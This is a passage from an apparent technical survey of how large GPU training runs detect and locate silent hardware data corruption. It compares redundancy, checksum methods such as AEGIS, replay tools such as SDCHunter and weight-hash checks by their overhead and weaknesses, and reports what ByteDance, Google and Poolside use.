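The median also wastes data because it has a higher variance than the mean. A run limited by normally distributed noise would need about 57% more replicas to match plain averaging. A trimmed mean that discards only the highest and lowest of 128 values would waste far less. With well-shuffled data, robust rules also lose little accuracy, as the earlier experiments without attacks showed.

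Running each computation twice detects an error, and running it three times allows a majority vote to correct it. DRACO (2018), a redundancy method, needs $2b+1$ copies of each gradient to outvote $b$ Byzantine workers. Even $b=1$ triples the computation, so 16,384 GPUs would do the work of about 5,500.

*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, reduces the extra computation needed to detect errors by using computation that training already repeats. Large training runs usually discard the intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory, then compute them again during the backward pass. SpareTrain compares the two versions to detect errors without a third computation. It duplicates the remaining operations partly while GPUs would otherwise be idle.

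Duplicating one replica at a time adds even less overhead. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a shadow replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. With 128 replicas, this adds 0.8% to the hardware. If the shadow takes the replicas in turn, a fault that corrupts every step would show up within 128 steps. A fault that corrupts one step in a hundred would take about 12,800 steps to show up, on average.

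**Checksums.** AEGIS also compares repeated computations, but it adds an algebraic check for matrix multiplication. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the product sum to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, 11 and 15, must give the same two numbers, and it does: $11+2\times15=41$ and $3\times11+4\times15=93$. If the GPU had returned 20 instead of 19, the first sum would be 42 and the check would fail. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than a second multiplication.

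Rounding makes checksums unreliable at the low precision of modern training, and Ma and colleagues could not get a checksum method to work on their defective nodes. AEGIS computes the checksum inside the GPU, before the GPU rounds the result to 16 bits. It then repeats any suspicious operation during idle periods to confirm the error. On jobs with around 10,000 GPUs, it slowed training by 0.86%. After its deployment, other methods found only one more corruption, though other errors could have escaped every method.

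**Replay.** An operator can also wait for a symptom, such as a loss spike, and then repeat the steps that led to it. ByteRobust, the system in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), divides the machines into groups in two different ways and replays the job on each group. If 16 machines are grouped by the rows and then the columns of a four-by-four grid, a fault that appears in the second row and the third column points to the one machine in both.

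Zheng and colleagues' SDCHunter gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of layers. Replaying fewer than 100 steps usually isolates the faulty group, and the job resumes within an hour. The comparison adds 1.1% to 3.9% to the running time. In one evaluation, SDCHunter found all of the confirmed defective GPUs, but that count may exclude GPUs that never fail during a replay, since these are hard to confirm as defective. With artificial faults, it found 91%.

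Replay is poor at reproducing rare faults. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, replaying 100 steps has a 63% chance of reproducing one. If the chance per step is 0.01%, the chance of reproducing an error falls to 1%.

Poolside periodically hashes the weights in every replica and checks that the hashes match. This catches errors that occur after gradient averaging, such as a mistake in the optimiser step on one machine. It misses a bad gradient that has already entered the average, because every replica then has the same wrong weights. Poolside also found software bugs this way, including one that left a single replica using more precise optimiser settings than the rest.

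| Defence | Reported or calculated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | up to 57% more replicas for the same noise | faults in the aggregation itself |
| DRACO, one bad worker | 3 times the gradient computation | cost |
| Two full copies | 2 times the computation | detects errors but cannot correct them |
| Shadow replica, 128 replicas | 0.8% more hardware | slow to find intermittent faults |
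| Recomputing steps with unusual updates | about 1% | small errors |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% to 6.76% | faults that repeat identically |
| AEGIS | 0.86% | operations it does not check |
| SDCHunter | 1.1% to 3.9%, plus replays | faults that cause no symptoms or rarely recur |

The overhead figures come from different models and clusters, so small differences between them mean little. But checking for errors clearly adds much less overhead than duplicating the whole computation.

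Another method, PAFT, deals with errors in gradient aggregation, which most of the other methods do not address directly. Xia and colleagues mention it as related work and do not describe any production use.

### What large operators report using

ByteDance has published the most detail. It runs AEGIS during training and uses SDCHunter as the first hardware check when a job behaves suspiciously. By mid-2026, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs. Google uses deterministic replay, according to Zheng and colleagues, but has not disclosed how its system works. Ma and colleagues report that, for Gemini, Google also scanned standby machines for silent corruption. Poolside stress-tests machines before they join a run and uses hash checks afterwards. Alibaba Cloud's Aegis is separate from ByteDance's AEGIS, and *Evolution of Aegis*, by Dong, Qian and colleagues, presents it as a general fault-diagnosis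 tool.

All of these systems try to find and remove the faulty machine, and none replaces gradient averaging with a robust aggregation rule. AEGIS borrows the idea of comparing workers. At the end of each step, it collects the checksum differences from all replicas and issues a warning if one is far above the 90th percentile, for example a million times larger. The workers exchange only a few diagnostic numbers for this, and their gradients are still averaged as usual.
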